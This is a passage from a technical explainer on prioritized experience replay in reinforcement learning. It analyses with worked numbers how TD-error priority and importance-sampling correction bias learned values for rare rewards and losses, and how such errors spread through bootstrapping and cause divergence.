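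In *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in a small test where an agent estimated the average reward of five actions. Every action had a true average of 2, with standard deviations ranging from 0.1 to 2.1. The buffer held one transition per action and received a new reward for the drawn action after each draw. With TD-error priority, the agent drew the noisiest action too often and the most stable one too rarely, and its estimates were less accurate than with a priority based on how much it could still learn.

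Prioritized replay can learn faster than uniform replay even when it oversamples noise. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues also built a grid maze with random rewards near the start and a larger, fixed reward at the end. Their maps of the sampled experiences show that TD-error priority concentrated on the noisy squares, while uniform replay favored the early parts of the path because those filled the buffer first. The agent with TD-error priority still learned faster than the agent with uniform replay.

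Random rewards are only one source of lasting error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists transitions that are corrupted or that the network cannot represent. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) notes that in continuous control, small changes in actions or observations can cause large swings in the value estimates, even for transitions the agent has learned well.

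An error that stays large over many replays is therefore a warning sign. Sujit, Nath and colleagues (2022) point out in *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* that prioritized replay keeps returning to such transitions even though the agent has failed to learn from them. An auditor can also find them by logging each transition's first and latest errors and looking for high replay counts with no improvement. If the error sums of similar transitions cancel out, that points to noise, while sums that all have the same sign suggest that the network can't fit the target or that the target keeps moving.

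A falling error can also be misleading. If the stored screens differ enough for the network to tell one coin flip from another, it can memorize the outcomes. The errors then shrink, but the agent has learned nothing that would help it predict the next flip.

### What researchers found in their buffers

Schaul and colleagues recorded the last-seen absolute TD error of every transition in their Atari buffers at intervals during training. In some games, the distribution was sharply peaked at first but soon spread out and became approximately heavy-tailed, with a few transitions having errors far above the rest. This happened under both uniform and prioritized replay, but sooner with prioritization. The distributions differed a lot between games, so the same α can produce very different replay counts in two environments.

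"Prioritized Experience Replay" reports that under uniform replay, some transitions left the buffer without ever being replayed, and many more were first replayed only long after they arrived. With DQN's settings, very few transitions are never replayed, but 14% wait more than 250,000 steps for their first replay and 2% wait more than 500,000. Prioritized replay directly addresses both problems by giving new transitions maximal initial priority.

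Schaul and colleagues also found that uniform replay is biased toward outdated data. They estimated that a typical sampled transition came from a policy hundreds of thousands of updates old. Under DQN's settings the average is 125,000 updates, so their estimate is somewhat high, but the concern is reasonable. Prioritized replay tends to sample recent transitions more often, because the agent has had less time to correct its errors on them and predicts new situations less well.

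"Prioritized Experience Replay" reports that replay counts varied widely under prioritized replay, though it gives no figures, and suggests that a transition's count roughly indicates how useful it was to the agent. It also proposes using the counts to steer exploration toward more useful experience. That may work in Atari games, which the paper describes as nearly deterministic. In an environment with random rewards, it would send the agent back to transitions whose rewards are as random as coin flips, because these have the highest counts even though the agent has nothing left to learn from them.

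In 2026, Sharony and colleagues published replay counts for a deep reinforcement learning agent. Their method sets each priority by multiplying the TD error by a vision-language model's score for whether short video clips show the agent making progress, and it draws part of each batch uniformly. After 250,000 steps of a simulated robot task, they compared the number of draws for several classes of transition with the number expected under uniform replay. Transitions from successful episodes made up 1.4% of the buffer and were drawn 2.17 times as often as expected. Those the model had scored as unsuccessful made up 81.1% and were drawn 0.91 times as often as expected.

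These ratios do not fully adjust for how long a transition has been in the buffer. Transitions still waiting for a score had a ratio of only 0.44, which Sharony and colleagues attribute to their being the newest. Age could also have inflated the ratio for successes. The runs used 10 expert demonstrations, and if the buffer contained these from the start, they would have been drawn more times than average even under uniform replay. Comparing each transition's draws with the number expected under uniform replay since it arrived, and recording its source, would settle whether age inflated the ratio.

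Logging the source policy also makes it possible to tell whether the most replayed transitions came from the agent or from another policy. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) describes an agent that trains on a mixture of its own exploration and steps from a fixed heuristic policy. Standard prioritization can draw the heuristic's transitions so often that they influence learning too heavily, so the method gives the agent's own exploration a higher priority.

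Even a complete log covers only what the agent stored. Pan and colleagues note that the buffer may contain only a small part of the state space, for example because exploration is difficult or memory is limited. An auditor should therefore also check which states are missing from the buffer.

### Gains and losses get equal priority

The priority formula uses |δ|, which ignores the sign of the error, so the unexpected reward and the missing one in the table both get 36 replays. An auditor can easily overlook the missing reward, because the stored reward is 0 and nothing in the transition marks it as unusual. A high reward that the agent already predicts has an error near 0, so it gets no more replays than an uneventful step.

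The claim that the method favors rare high rewards is partly true when the rewards are unpredictable. Suppose an action gives a reward of 100 one time in a hundred and otherwise nothing, and the agent has learned its true value of 1. Each rewarded transition has an error of +99 and each unrewarded one an error of −1. At α = 0.6, the agent draws each rewarded transition about 16 times as often as each unrewarded one, so rewarded transitions make up 1% of this action's transitions but 14% of its draws. If the rare outcome were a loss of 100 instead, it would also make up 14% of the draws. The agent oversamples the rare outcome because its error is large, whether the outcome is good or bad.

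Whenever an estimate equals the average of the stored outcomes, the positive and negative errors have equal total size. At α = 1, half the draws for that action therefore go to outcomes better than expected and half to worse ones. At lower α, more of the draws go to the side with more numerous, smaller errors, which in the jackpot example is the misses.

The claim is probably appealing partly because of examples like the Blind Cliffwalk, where the only large early surprise is a gain. Once the agent has learned to expect a reward, each failure to get it is a negative surprise. Where failures are rare, they can dominate replay from the start. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives examples of rare events in drone networks that prioritized replay can emphasize, and all of them are bad: sudden congestion, failed handovers, drained batteries and poor service for high-priority users.

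Schaul and colleagues considered giving positive errors a higher priority than negative errors of the same size, but their preliminary experiments were inconclusive, and the standard method treats both alike. An auditor can check a particular run by comparing the share of draws with positive errors to the share with negative errors. The auditor can also compare the share of draws with a reward to the share of rewarded transitions in the buffer. If rewarded transitions are drawn disproportionately often but their errors are mostly negative, the agent has been repeatedly lowering its estimates for steps that earned a reward.

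## Calculating how far prioritization moves a learned value

Replay counts don't show what value the agent learns for an action that gives a reward of 100 one time in a hundred, because importance-sampling weights shrink the updates from frequently replayed transitions and the unrewarded transitions pull the estimate back down. In *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020) made it possible to calculate this value by proving that uneven sampling with one loss function has the same average effect as uniform sampling with another.

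A loss function turns each TD error δ into a penalty that training tries to reduce. Its gradient determines how hard, and in which direction, a transition pushes the estimate. Three loss functions matter here:

- Squared error, δ²/2, pushes in proportion to the error, as in the Q-learning rule.
- Absolute error, |δ|, pushes equally hard whatever the size of the error.
- The Huber loss behaves like squared error up to a threshold, usually 1, and like absolute error beyond it. Clipping TD errors to the range from −1 to 1 in the update, as DQN does, has the same effect.

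### Exchanging a sampling rule for a loss function

Let v_i be the number that sets transition i's share of the draws. In proportional prioritized replay this is |δ_i|^α, if the small constant ε is 0. If g_i is the gradient for transition i, the average gradient under prioritized sampling is

Σ (v_i / Σ v_k) · g_i

Now take uniform replay with a different loss, whose gradient is h_i. Its average gradient is

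(1/N) · Σ h_i

The two averages are equal if h_i = v_i · g_i / v̄ for every transition, where v̄ is the mean of v over the buffer. Substituting this into the second formula gives the first, because N · v̄ = Σ v_k. Drawing a transition three times as often therefore has the same average effect as drawing it at the normal rate and making each update three times as large.

A designer can also work in reverse, starting from the loss that uniform replay should minimize and deriving a sampling rule with the same average gradient. The loss used with that rule only has to have a gradient in the same direction as the original's on every transition, since a sampling probability can't be negative. *MAC-PO* (2023), which applies prioritized replay to teams of agents, describes the theorem as a recipe for this conversion.

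### How prioritization raises the power of the loss

For prioritized replay with a loss of |δ|^τ / τ, where τ = 2 is squared error and τ = 1 is absolute error, three factors determine how hard a transition pushes on average:

1. Its sampling probability is proportional to |δ|^α.
2. Its importance-sampling weight is proportional to that probability raised to the power −β, and so to |δ|^(−αβ).
3. The gradient of its loss has size |δ|^(τ − 1).

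The product is proportional to |δ|^(τ + α − αβ − 1), which is the gradient of a loss with power τ + α − αβ. Written out in full, the loss that gives uniform replay the same average gradient is

L(δ) = c · N · |δ|^(τ + α − αβ) / (τ + α − αβ)

with c = min |δ_k|^(αβ) / Σ |δ_k|^α. The minimum comes from dividing the weights by the largest one in the buffer. The derivation treats c as a constant when taking the gradient. Since c is the same for every transition, it changes the speed of learning but not the value at which the pushes balance.

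With squared error, the power is 2 + α(1 − β), which exceeds 2 whenever α is above 0 and β is below 1. It is 2.36 at α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, and 3 at α = 1 and β = 0. For the last case, Pan and colleagues independently showed that prioritized sampling with squared error amounts to minimizing a cubic loss.

The power matters when the same action in the same state has had different outcomes, because a single estimate can't match all of them. Minimizing squared error gives the mean of the outcomes, where the positive and negative errors cancel. Minimizing absolute error gives the median, with as many outcomes above the estimate as below. A power above 2 gives the largest errors more influence than they have on the mean, and as the power grows, the estimate approaches the midpoint between the best and worst outcomes. In general, the estimate is biased unless τ + α − αβ equals 2.

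### A one-in-a-hundred chance of 100

The action that gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing has a true value of 1, assuming it ends the episode. Fujimoto and colleagues don't give a numerical example, so the estimates below are calculated from their formula, not measured in experiments.

If the estimate is Q, a win has an error of 100 − Q and a miss has an error of size Q. With squared error, α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each pushes with its error raised to the power 1.36. The estimate stops moving on average when

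0.01 · (100 − Q)^1.36 = 0.99 · Q^1.36

Dividing and taking the root gives (100 − Q) / Q = 99^(1/1.36) = 29.3, so Q = 100 / 30.3 = 3.30. The agent values the action at more than three times its true value of 1. When the estimate is 1, the wins still push it up about five times as hard as the misses push it down. As the estimate rises, the misses produce larger errors. The pushes balance at 3.30, where wins make up only 7% of the action's draws.

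| Squared error with | Power of the equivalent loss | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| uniform replay, or full correction (β = 1) | 2 | 1.00 |
| α = 0.6, β = 0.4 | 2.36 | 3.30 |
| α = 0.6, β = 0 | 2.6 | 5.36 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 3 | 9.13 |

If the agent also has a second action that always gives 2, it learns that action's value correctly, because the action has only one outcome. With uniform replay or full correction, the agent chooses the second action. In the last three rows of the table, it prefers the gamble and loses an average of 1 each time it chooses. More experience with the gamble doesn't help, because the new outcomes arrive in the same proportions and are treated the same way.

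For any action with two possible outcomes, the estimate under squared error is

Q = low + (high − low) / (1 + ((1 − ρ) / ρ)^(1/m))

where ρ is the probability of the higher outcome and m = 1 + α(1 − β). Anyone who has logged the outcomes of an action can use this to see how far the sampling has moved its value.

For rank-based priority, suppose the buffer holds 1,000 outcomes of this action and the 10 wins among them occupy the first ten ranks. At the usual starting values for this variant, α = 0.7 and β = 0.5, the estimate is about 4.5. Without correction, it is about 16.8. Rank-based priority is robust to an outlier becoming more extreme, but here it distorts the value more than proportional priority does.

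### Rare losses and rewards that sometimes fail

If the rare outcome is a loss of 100, every sign in the calculation flips. The true value is −1, and the squared-error estimates become −3.30, −5.36 and −9.13. The setting that made the agent gamble on a rare gain therefore also makes it accept a certain loss of 2 to avoid a risk whose average loss is only 1.

Prioritization can also lower the value of an action whose rewards are all positive. If the action usually gives 100 and occasionally nothing, the rare outcome is the failure. At α = 0.6 and β = 0.4:

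| Chance of getting 100 | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.62 |
| 1% | 1 | 3.30 |
| 10% | 10 | 16.6 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 90% | 90 | 83.4 |
| 99% | 99 | 96.7 |

An agent choosing between the 99% chance and a sure 97 takes the 97. With squared error, prioritized replay exaggerates whichever outcome is rare, so the claim that it favors rare high rewards holds for the first three rows but is reversed in the last two, where the high reward is common.

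At 50% there is no bias, as with the coin flips between +1 and −1. Unlearnable noise biases the value only if the distribution of outcomes is skewed.

### How the loss function changes the answer

With the Huber loss, a win in the original gamble can push no harder than an error of 1 would. Under uniform replay the estimate therefore settles where 0.01 × 1 = 0.99 × Q, at about 0.01, or a hundredth of the true value. Prioritized replay draws the wins more often, and this partly makes up for the limit on their push. At α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the balance becomes

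0.01 · (100 − Q)^0.36 = 0.99 · Q^1.36

and the estimate rises to about 0.12. Both sampling methods undervalue the rare reward, and prioritization moves the estimate toward the truth.

| Sampling | Estimate with Huber loss | Estimate with absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| uniform | 0.01 | 0 |
| α = 0.6, β = 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.0003 |
| α = 0.6, β = 0 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the bottom row, prioritization without importance-sampling correction gives the right value. For absolute error this holds whatever the outcomes are, because the power is 1 + 1 = 2 and the estimate is the mean. For the Huber loss it depends on the size of the prize. With a prize of 100, the misses have an error of exactly 1 when the estimate is correct, which is where the loss changes from quadratic to linear. If the prize were 10, the true value would be 0.1 and the same settings would give 0.31.

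An agent trained with prioritized replay and the Huber loss correctly turns down the gamble for a sure 2, but it would also turn it down for a sure 0.5. The same error is more worrying when the rare outcome is a loss. The agent values a 1% risk of losing 100 at −0.12, so it won't give up 0.5 to avoid an average loss of 1. With uniform replay, it wouldn't give up even 0.02. Where rare disasters matter, uniform replay with a Huber loss can therefore be more dangerous than prioritized replay with the same loss.

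Fujimoto and colleagues argue that some bias is less harmful than other bias. In deep reinforcement learning, many large errors come from a network's faulty estimate of the next state rather than from real outcomes, so it can make sense to reduce their influence. They suggest that a power between 1 and 2 is a reasonable compromise between the mean and the robust median. Prioritized replay with absolute error always falls in that range. This is a good argument when the outliers are mistakes, but the loss function treats real outliers the same way. The gamble's outlier is real, and ignoring it can make the value wrong by a factor of a hundred or more.

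Fujimoto and colleagues' experiments with TD3, an algorithm for controlling simulated robots that trains with squared error, fit the theory only loosely. Over ten runs per task, adding prioritized replay lowered the average score on Humanoid, the hardest of five tasks, from 6,438 to 5,629. On the other four, the 95% confidence intervals overlapped. They attribute prioritized replay's poor record in simulated robot control to its bias toward outliers. However, the simulated physics is deterministic, so the lopsided errors would have to come mainly from the network and its moving targets, and the experiments don't isolate those. Stronger evidence comes from comparing a corrected form of prioritized replay with a uniformly sampled loss that has the same average gradient. The two scored about equally on all five tasks, so the change in the average gradient mattered more there than which transitions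 the agent drew.

A more robust loss was not enough by itself. In the appendix to *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, TD3 performed poorly with a plain Huber loss. Saglam and colleagues, who work on the same type of agent, also found that changes to the sampling rule fell short of their potential as long as the agents still used the squared error.

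### The same average with less noise

The theorem also shows how prioritization can help even when it leaves the learned value unchanged. Suppose the estimate for the gamble is already correct. Under uniform replay with squared error, 99% of updates push the estimate down by 1 and 1% push it up by 99, before scaling by the learning rate. These updates average 0 but have a variance of 99.

With absolute error and α = 1, half the draws are wins and half are misses. When updates are scaled to give the same average gradient, each has size 1.98, up or down, and the variance is 3.9. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that no other pairing of loss and priority gives a lower variance for the same average gradient. They attribute the gain to taking equal steps instead of mixing many small ones with a few huge ones.

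Squared error with full correction gets most of this benefit. At α = 0.6 and β = 1, the variance for the gamble is about 8.3, and the estimate stays centered on 1. Absolute error needs no weights, but its steps don't shrink as the estimate approaches its target, so the estimate can keep overshooting when the learning rate is high.

### Clipped and rescaled rewards

DQN also clips rewards, so the prize of 100 and the sure reward of 2 both enter the buffer as 1. After clipping, the gamble's value is 0.01. All its errors are now at most 1, so the Huber loss acts like squared error and prioritization pushes the estimate up again, to 0.033 at α = 0.6 and β = 0.4. This is 3.3 times too high but still below the sure reward's value of 1, so the agent makes the right choice.

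The agent does so only because clipping makes the prizes equal. It would also choose a sure 2 over a 50% chance of 100, because the expected rewards after clipping are 1 and 0.5, and it would give up an average of 48 each time.

If all rewards are instead divided by 100, the gamble is again worth 0.01 and the agent again estimates it at 0.033, but the sure reward of 2 becomes 0.02. The agent now prefers the gamble, whereas it preferred the sure reward with unscaled rewards and the same Huber loss. Because the Huber threshold stays at 1, a change of units can reverse an agent's choice even though every reward keeps its relative size.

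The estimate also depends on when the program clips the TD error. The figure of 0.12 for unclipped rewards assumes that the program computes the priority from the full error and clips only the update. If it clips the error first and stores the clipped value as the priority, a win's priority never exceeds 1, and the estimate falls to 0.034.

This limits what the original Atari results can show about rare rewards. Schaul and colleagues used both kinds of clipping, so a reward of 100 counted the same as a reward of 1. The games were also nearly deterministic, so few actions had outcomes as skewed as the gamble's.

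### What the calculation assumes

The figures describe the value of one action in one state, stored in a table and learned without bootstrapping. They also assume that the buffer's contents are fixed and match the true odds, but a small sample may not match them. For example, 37% of buffers holding 100 outcomes of the gamble contain no win, and no loss function or priority rule can produce an estimate above 0 from those buffers.

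The theorem also assumes that every priority is up to date, but real priorities lag behind. If the program last computed them when the estimate was 0.1, the misses still have priorities based on an error of only 0.1. With those priorities frozen, squared error at α = 0.6 and β = 0.4 would drive the estimate toward 10.8 instead of 3.30. Frozen priorities from when the estimate was 10 would drive it toward 2.2. Stale priorities can therefore make the estimate swing well past its balance point in both directions before it settles. Setting ε to 0 makes little difference here, since neither kind of outcome has an error near 0 at the balance point.

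The theorem divides each weight by the largest weight in the whole buffer. According to the appendix to *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, OpenAI's Baselines code does this too, while Google's Dopamine uses the largest weight in the batch. For the gamble alone, the choice hardly matters with batches of 32, because nearly every batch contains a miss and misses have the largest weight.

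Under these assumptions, the bias disappears with full correction (β = 1) or when outcomes are symmetric. It also disappears if each action always has the same outcome and the agent keeps its values in a table, because the agent can then reduce every error to zero, which minimizes every loss. A neural network may be unable to do this even in a deterministic environment, because fitting the value of one state can disturb the value of another. Bootstrapping can then pass the resulting errors on to earlier states.

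Removing the bias from the average update doesn't guarantee good learning. In FrozenLake, returns fell as α rose even with full correction, and the theorem can't explain this because it covers only the average gradient.

### Is the bias harmless early in training?

Schaul and colleagues raised β gradually because they hypothesized that a small bias does little harm while the policy, the data and the targets are still changing. An early version of their agent, which had no importance-sampling weights, instead lowered α from 0.5 to 0. By the formula, this also returns the power to 2, but it phases out prioritized sampling.

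Some bias may also be worth accepting at first because it can speed up learning. Pan and colleagues proved that gradient descent on a cubic loss reduces large total errors faster than descent on a squared loss. In one of their examples, the cubic loss reduced the total loss from 2,000 to 570 faster. The gain is less certain for a prioritized buffer, because its average gradient equals the cubic gradient divided by the mean priority, which is also large when errors are large. The gain therefore depends on how unequal the errors are. If every transition had an error of 10, prioritized and uniform replay would be identical.

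Schaul and colleagues' Atari test of the correction can't show whether early bias is harmless, because it left out the gradual schedule. The uncorrected agent also used a quarter of the fully corrected agent's step size, so any difference between them could have come from the correction or the step size.

The experiment by Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof is a much better test, because it used exactly this choice between the gamble and a sure 2, with α = 0.6. The squared-error formula predicts that the gamble's estimated value falls below 2 when β exceeds 0.70. The agent should therefore gamble when β is below 0.70, for an average return of 1, and take the sure reward when β is above it.

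| β | Calculated estimate for the gamble | Predicted average return | Return measured by Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.30 | 1 | 1.02 |
| 0.7 | 1.995 | between 1 and 2 | 1.71 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 1.98 |
| rising from 0.4 to 1 | 3.30, falling to 1.00 | about 1.5 | 1.59 |

The last prediction assumes that β rises linearly and reaches 0.70 halfway through training, so the agent should gamble for the first half of the run and make the safe choice for the second. The measured averages are close to the predictions in every row, even though the calculation ignores exploration, stale priorities and the time an agent needs to learn. With a Huber loss and a threshold of 1, the formula would have predicted the safe choice at every β.

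On this evidence, the defense is right about the final policy. The agent did switch to the safe action, and the calculated estimate is down to 1.17 nine-tenths of the way through a linear schedule. But the defense is wrong about the losses before the switch. The agent chose badly for half the run, which matters if the rewards earned during training count, as they do for a system that learns while in use.

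The defense also depends on β reaching 1. If a developer stops a run 40% of the way through its schedule, β is 0.64, and the saved agent still values the gamble at 2.2 and takes it. The same happens if the schedule is much longer than the run. An agent that keeps learning indefinitely has no final phase to remove the bias, so it needs full correction or a different loss from the start.

A bias against an action can be harder to undo than a bias in its favor. An agent that overvalues an action with a rare win of 100 keeps choosing it, so its buffer stays full of outcomes that can correct the estimate once β has risen. If the rare outcome is a loss of 100, the agent undervalues the action and takes it only when exploring. By the time β reaches 1, most of the old outcomes may have left the buffer, and the corrected estimate depends on the few that remain.

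## Checking whether the error spreads to other states

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, an agent that trains on squared error values a one-in-a-hundred chance of a reward of 100 at 3.30 instead of 1. Bootstrapping can carry this error to the states that lead to the gamble, and the maximum over actions passes on overestimates more easily than underestimates. A neural network can also raise the values of states that only resemble the gamble.

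### How a wrong value travels

Suppose the choice between the gamble and a sure 2 comes at the end of a long corridor, with γ = 0.99. The best option there is worth 2, but the agent's highest estimate is 3.30. Fifty steps earlier, the correct value of walking on is 1.21, but the agent's estimate is 2.00. If an exit there gives a sure reward of 1.5, the agent should take it. Instead it walks on and picks the gamble, which yields 1 on average, worth only 0.61 at the exit. Prioritization adds no new bias in the corridor because each step has a single outcome, but only discounting shrinks the existing bias, which takes 69 steps to halve.

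Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof tested a short version of this problem. Their agent could take a safe path that gives a reward of 1 after eleven steps, or a risky path that gives a reward of 80 after two steps, but only one time in a hundred. The risky path's average reward is 0.8, but the single-state formula gives an agent's estimate of 2.64 before discounting. With β rising from 0.4 toward 1, the average return over training was 0.84 under prioritized replay and 0.94 under uniform replay. The distorted value at the end of the risky path therefore affected the agent's choice at the start.

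The maximum in the Q-learning target passes overestimates to earlier states more readily than underestimates. If the only alternative to the gamble is worth 0, the estimate of 3.30 passes to earlier states in full. If the prize is replaced by a loss of 100, the estimate is −3.30, but the maximum selects the 0 and earlier states get the correct value. Because the priority rule ignores the sign of the error, this asymmetry is a better argument than the sampling rule itself for the claim that prioritized replay favors rare high rewards.

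Random errors also raise the maximum. If two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is off by +1 or −1 at random, the larger estimate is +1 three times out of four, and the target is 0.5 too high on average. Double Q-learning reduces this bias, but it does little to correct the gamble's 3.30, because both its networks learned from the same skewed draws.

A shared network can spread errors between states even if no path connects them, and it becomes unstable when an update also raises its own target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two states whose estimated values depend on one weight, w. The first state has value w and leads to the second, which has value 2w. All rewards are 0, so the correct weight is 0. An update to the first state changes w in proportion to γ · 2w − w, or 0.98w at γ = 0.99. This raises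 the target almost twice as much as the estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting weight of 1, the first state's estimate passes 100 after 50 such updates.

The example is stable if the agent updates each state in proportion to how often it visits that state. The second state then gets several updates for each update of the first, and those extra updates pull w back to 0. A target network only slows the growth. The "deadly triad" in the title is Sutton and Barto's name for the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning that causes this problem. Prioritized replay changes how often the agent updates each state, so it can create the imbalance that makes the values grow.

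### Overestimation in a 50-state chain

Panahi and colleagues studied this interaction in their 50-state chain. In the prediction version, the agent starts at the left end and moves left or right at random until it reaches the right end, where it gets the only reward, 1. The task is to estimate each state's value under this random movement, with γ = 0.99. The correct value is about 0.88 one step from the reward, 0.03 at 25 steps, and close to 0 at the start.

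Panahi and colleagues measured the average squared gap between the estimated and correct values, weighted by how often the random walk visits each state, so errors near the start count most. They compared uniform replay with the full published algorithm and with a simple form of prioritization that sets α = 1 and omits the correction weights and the uniform share of draws. Some agents kept their values in a table, and others used a network with two layers of 32 units. They tested more than 50 combinations of learning rate, batch size and buffer size, with 30 runs of each.

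With values stored in a table, simple prioritization worked much like prioritized sweeping. Most of the sampling probability went first to the rewarded transition and then moved backward through the chain. Uniform replay concentrated on the early states because the random walk visited them most. All the prioritized methods learned accurate values faster than uniform replay.

With a network, simple prioritization spread its draws more evenly, because the random starting weights gave every state some TD error. The full algorithm produced a stranger pattern, with stripes and isolated bright spots away from the reward, and Panahi and colleagues could not explain it. These sampling maps come from single runs, so the details may vary between runs.

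Under simple prioritization, the network's value error rose early in training, then fell to the level of the other prioritized methods. This early rise did not occur with the table. Panahi and colleagues suggest that the agent sampled the final transition too often, which made the network overestimate nearby states. The agent then replayed those states more often because of their new errors, and the overestimation spread along the chain.

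Their test with target networks supports this explanation. The early spike was largest without a target network, smaller when they refreshed the target network every 100 updates, and smaller still when they refreshed it every 500. At 500, the learned values looked much like those in the table, but prioritized replay had only a small advantage over uniform replay, because a slow target network also delays the spread of correct values.

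Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026), in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, measured how that delay affects DQN with uniform replay on four MinAtar games. Refreshing the target network a tenth as often lowered the agent's normalized score over training by 23%. Slowing the target network is therefore useful for testing whether bootstrapping causes a spike, but relying on it to remove the spike can lower the agent's score substantially.

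The full published algorithm showed no spike. Panahi and colleagues attribute this to its correction weights, but the full algorithm also uses a lower α and some uniform sampling, so the comparison doesn't show how much the weights contributed. Recomputing the priorities more often did not reduce the spike, which suggests that stale priorities were not its main cause. The spike appeared at most of the batch and buffer sizes tested, though larger batches reduced it, particularly with small buffers.

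The problem lasted when Panahi and colleagues added skewed noise with a mean of 0 to the final reward. The value error under simple prioritization grew during training, while uniform replay and the full algorithm both ended with low errors. The single-state calculation predicts a wrong value for the final step, since α = 1 without correction is equivalent to a cubic loss. But the random walk spends so little time at the final step that an error there would barely affect the weighted average, so the wrong value had probably spread much further.

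### Impossible values in Atari games

van Hasselt and colleagues looked for runaway values on a much larger scale. They varied the rule for computing targets, the number of real rewards in each target, the size of the network and the strength of prioritization. This gave 336 settings, each of which they ran three times on 57 Atari games, for a total of 57,456 runs of about 20 million frames.

The games clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1, and γ was 0.99. No true value could therefore exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which adds up to 100. van Hasselt and colleagues counted a run as "soft divergence" if the size of any estimate went above that limit. From α = 0 to α = 2, the share of such runs rose as follows:

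| Target rule | Uniform replay | Strongest prioritization |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning without a target network | 52% | 77% |
| Double Q-learning with a target network | 2% | 23% |

Double Q-learning with strong prioritization was still more stable than plain Q-learning with uniform replay, so the target rule mattered more than the replay rule. But double Q-learning didn't make prioritization safe. Leaving out the correction weights raised the share of diverging runs by up to another 10%, mainly at α = 1 and α = 2. The weights used β = 0.4, which corrects only partially, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of full correction.

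These figures probably exaggerate the risk at ordinary settings. An exponent of 2 is far above the usual 0.6. Van Hasselt and colleagues also kept the same step size throughout, whereas Schaul and colleagues had to cut theirs to a quarter for prioritized replay. Some of the instability may therefore have come from steps too large for batches with many large errors.

Plain Q-learning passed the limit in 94% of runs when it bootstrapped after one step, but in only 21% when its targets first added up ten steps of real rewards. It was less stable with larger networks, passing the limit in 67% of runs compared with 53% for small ones. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a more flexible network should be able to update one state's value without changing the values of others.

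No run diverged without bound. Estimates often rose above a million, then usually fell back below 100. The two-state example behaves the same way if the network has a second adjustable parameter. Its values grow at first, then return to 0. An agent with plausible values at the end of training may therefore have chosen actions based on impossible values for part of the run.

Runs with impossibly high values tended to have poor scores, and so did runs with α = 1 or 2. The high values may not have caused the poor scores, since a bad setting could produce both. In some Q-learning runs, the values were around 1,000 but the agent still played reasonably well, which van Hasselt and colleagues take as a sign that the values still ranked the actions in roughly the right order.

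### When the target itself is wrong

The Atari study shows that heavy prioritization can destabilize values, but TD error can also be a poor guide to what to replay even when values don't diverge. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, explain why by comparing Q-learning with a one-step task. In a one-step task, an agent that overestimates an action tries it, sees the actual reward and lowers the estimate, which they call corrective feedback. With bootstrapping, the agent trains toward another estimate, so even frequent visits to a state may not correct its value.

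Suppose turning left at the junction earns 1 and leads to a corridor that the agent values at 3.0 but that is really worth 1.0. With γ = 0.9, the correct value of turning left is 1.9, but the agent's target is 3.7. If the agent's estimate is already correct, the TD error is +1.8, so the transition gets a high priority. Each replay then moves the estimate further from the truth. Once the estimate reaches 3.7, the TD error is 0 and the transition looks fully learned, even though its value is off by 1.8.

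The left turn's value can stay wrong after the agent corrects the corridor's value to 1.0. The error on the left turn is then −1.8, but the buffer still holds the transition's old priority near 0, so the agent may never replay it again. New visits to the junction would fix the estimate, because new transitions enter the buffer with the highest priority. But if the agent no longer goes there, the wrong value can persist longer than it would under uniform replay.

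Prioritization doesn't always make this worse, because the corridor's transitions may also have large errors, and then the agent replays and corrects them too. Replaying transitions with large errors fails to fix the mistake when the transition that causes it is rare in the buffer, has a stale priority, or has a small TD error because its target is wrong.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small tree of seven states, where only the states at the bottom give a reward. The agent visits those states least often, so it corrects their values slowly, and updates to other states keep changing those values because the network treats some states alike. Meanwhile, the states higher up get many updates toward wrong targets. If the agent updates the tree from the bottom up, it learns the correct values in only a few rounds.

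They also prove that for some larger trees, the number of rounds grows at least as fast as γ^−H, where H sets the depth of the tree and the number of states is 2^H. This holds for training on the latest policy's data and for uniform training on a replay buffer, even when the buffer contains every transition. At γ = 0.99, this lower bound grows slowly, reaching only 1.22 for a tree with H = 20, which has about a million states. The proof therefore shows that the problem can become severe in principle, but not that it is severe at DQN's usual discount factor.

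Kumar and colleagues derived the sampling rule that would best reduce the error in the values. It gives a transition a probability proportional to

|TD error| × exp(−|value after the update − correct value|)

Prioritized replay uses only the first factor. If two transitions have the same TD error, but training would leave one with the correct value and the other 2 away from it, this rule draws the first about 7 times as often as the second, while prioritized replay draws them equally often.

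The correct values are unknown during training, so DisCor trains a second network to estimate how much error has built up in each target, and gives less weight to transitions whose targets are unreliable. Kumar and colleagues also dropped the TD-error factor to make the rule practical. The method they tested is therefore closer to an opposite of prioritized replay than to an extension of it.

Kumar and colleagues' experiments in small environments support the central argument. During some periods of training, the value error grew most in the states the agent visited most, even though the agent had every transition available. On six simulated robot tasks, prioritized replay did poorly and DisCor usually did better than unweighted training. They attribute the poor results of prioritized replay to wrong targets, but the comparison measured task success, not the accuracy of the targets.

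*Regret Minimization Experience Replay in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares weighting by TD error with DisCor more directly, in a five-state example. TD-error weighting reduced the TD error faster, but DisCor produced more accurate values. A falling TD error is therefore not enough to show that prioritization is improving what the agent has learned.

### Tests in recent agents

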